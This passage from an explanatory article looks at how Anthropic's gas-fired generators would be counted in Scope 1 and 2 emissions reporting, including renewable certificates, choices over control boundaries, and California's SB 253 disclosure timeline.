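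The last column matters because renewable certificates can make a company's electricity look much cleaner than it is. A wind farm's owner receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour generated and can sell the certificates separately from the electricity. If Anthropic had bought the generators' 11.9 TWh from OnePWR, it could also have spent about $36 million on 11.9 million certificates at $3 each. It could then have reported zero Scope 2 emissions under one of the two standard methods, although the engines would still have emitted 5.5 million tonnes. The other method excludes certificates, but companies tend to advertise the lower number.

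Certificates can't lower a company's reported Scope 1 emissions, and neither can carbon removal, which companies have to report separately. Buying the generators is therefore the arrangement that makes Anthropic's emissions hardest to hide, although Anthropic probably chose it for business reasons.

The difference may shrink. Heatmap reported that the organization behind the Protocol has drafted stricter rules for clean energy claims under Scope 2. The Clean Energy Buyers Association, a trade group, called the proposal "inefficient and infeasible for most buyers".

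The Protocol also leaves some room for interpretation about ownership, because it lets a company decide which emissions are its own by ownership share, financial control or operational control. If a contractor had full authority over how the engines run, Anthropic could choose operational control and argue that the emissions belong in the contractor's Scope 1. That argument would be weak for machines that Anthropic owns and that run only for its data centers. Anthropic's responsibility for fuel costs at some of its gas-powered sites also suggests that the emissions are its own, but this isn't conclusive because a tenant can also pay for fuel.

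### California's disclosure law

A California law, SB 253, will probably provide the first official figures for Anthropic's emissions. It applies to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state, and it covers their emissions everywhere, so a site in Texas would count. Raimonde and Maxwell reported that companies would have to start disclosing Scope 1 and 2 emissions in November 2026 and that the Scope 3 requirement should take effect in 2027.

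A spokesperson said Anthropic was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting company, to measure its footprint and comply with the law. Anthropic also hired a former Salesforce employee to help build up its sustainability reporting. As of early December, Anthropic does not appear to have published an emissions report.

The first report will contain little about the generators because it will cover a period before most or all of them start running. If the first engines start in 2027, their emissions should appear in a report in 2028. The law requires companies to disclose emissions but not to reduce them, and the maximum fine is $500,000 a year, which is trivial for Anthropic. Embarrassment and investor pressure are likely to matter more than the fine.

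Anthropic could put off reporting much of its footprint until 2027. Raimonde and Maxwell pointed out that it rents capacity from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and might class the emissions from those data centers as Scope 3, which it would not have to report before then. Maura Hodge of the accounting firm KPMG also told them that there was no standard way to measure the emissions from training a model or making AI hardware.

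The generators are a much easier case, because an accountant can work out their carbon dioxide emissions from the gas bills to within a few percent. Methane slip is harder to work out because it doesn't appear on the bills. Anthropic would have to test the exhaust or rely on a standard emission factor, which is probably too high for new engines.

These rules could make comparisons between AI companies misleading. A company that owns gas generators will report large Scope 1 emissions, while a competitor that rents a data center with identical generators may report none. Anthropic's Scope 1 emissions could rise from very little to several million tonnes even if its total emissions rise by much less, for example if the generators replace power from a gas-heavy grid. Comparisons with OpenAI or xAI would be more reliable if they used the sum of all three scopes, once the companies publish them.

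The reporting requirements could also weaken. California has already postponed its original deadline, and business groups have lobbied against the law. A European Union directive would require Anthropic to report all its emissions by 2029, but the EU has narrowed and delayed it.

Even a complete report under SB 253 would be of limited use to people who live near the generators. It would give company-wide greenhouse gas totals and would not have to include nitrogen oxides, formaldehyde or emissions from individual sites.
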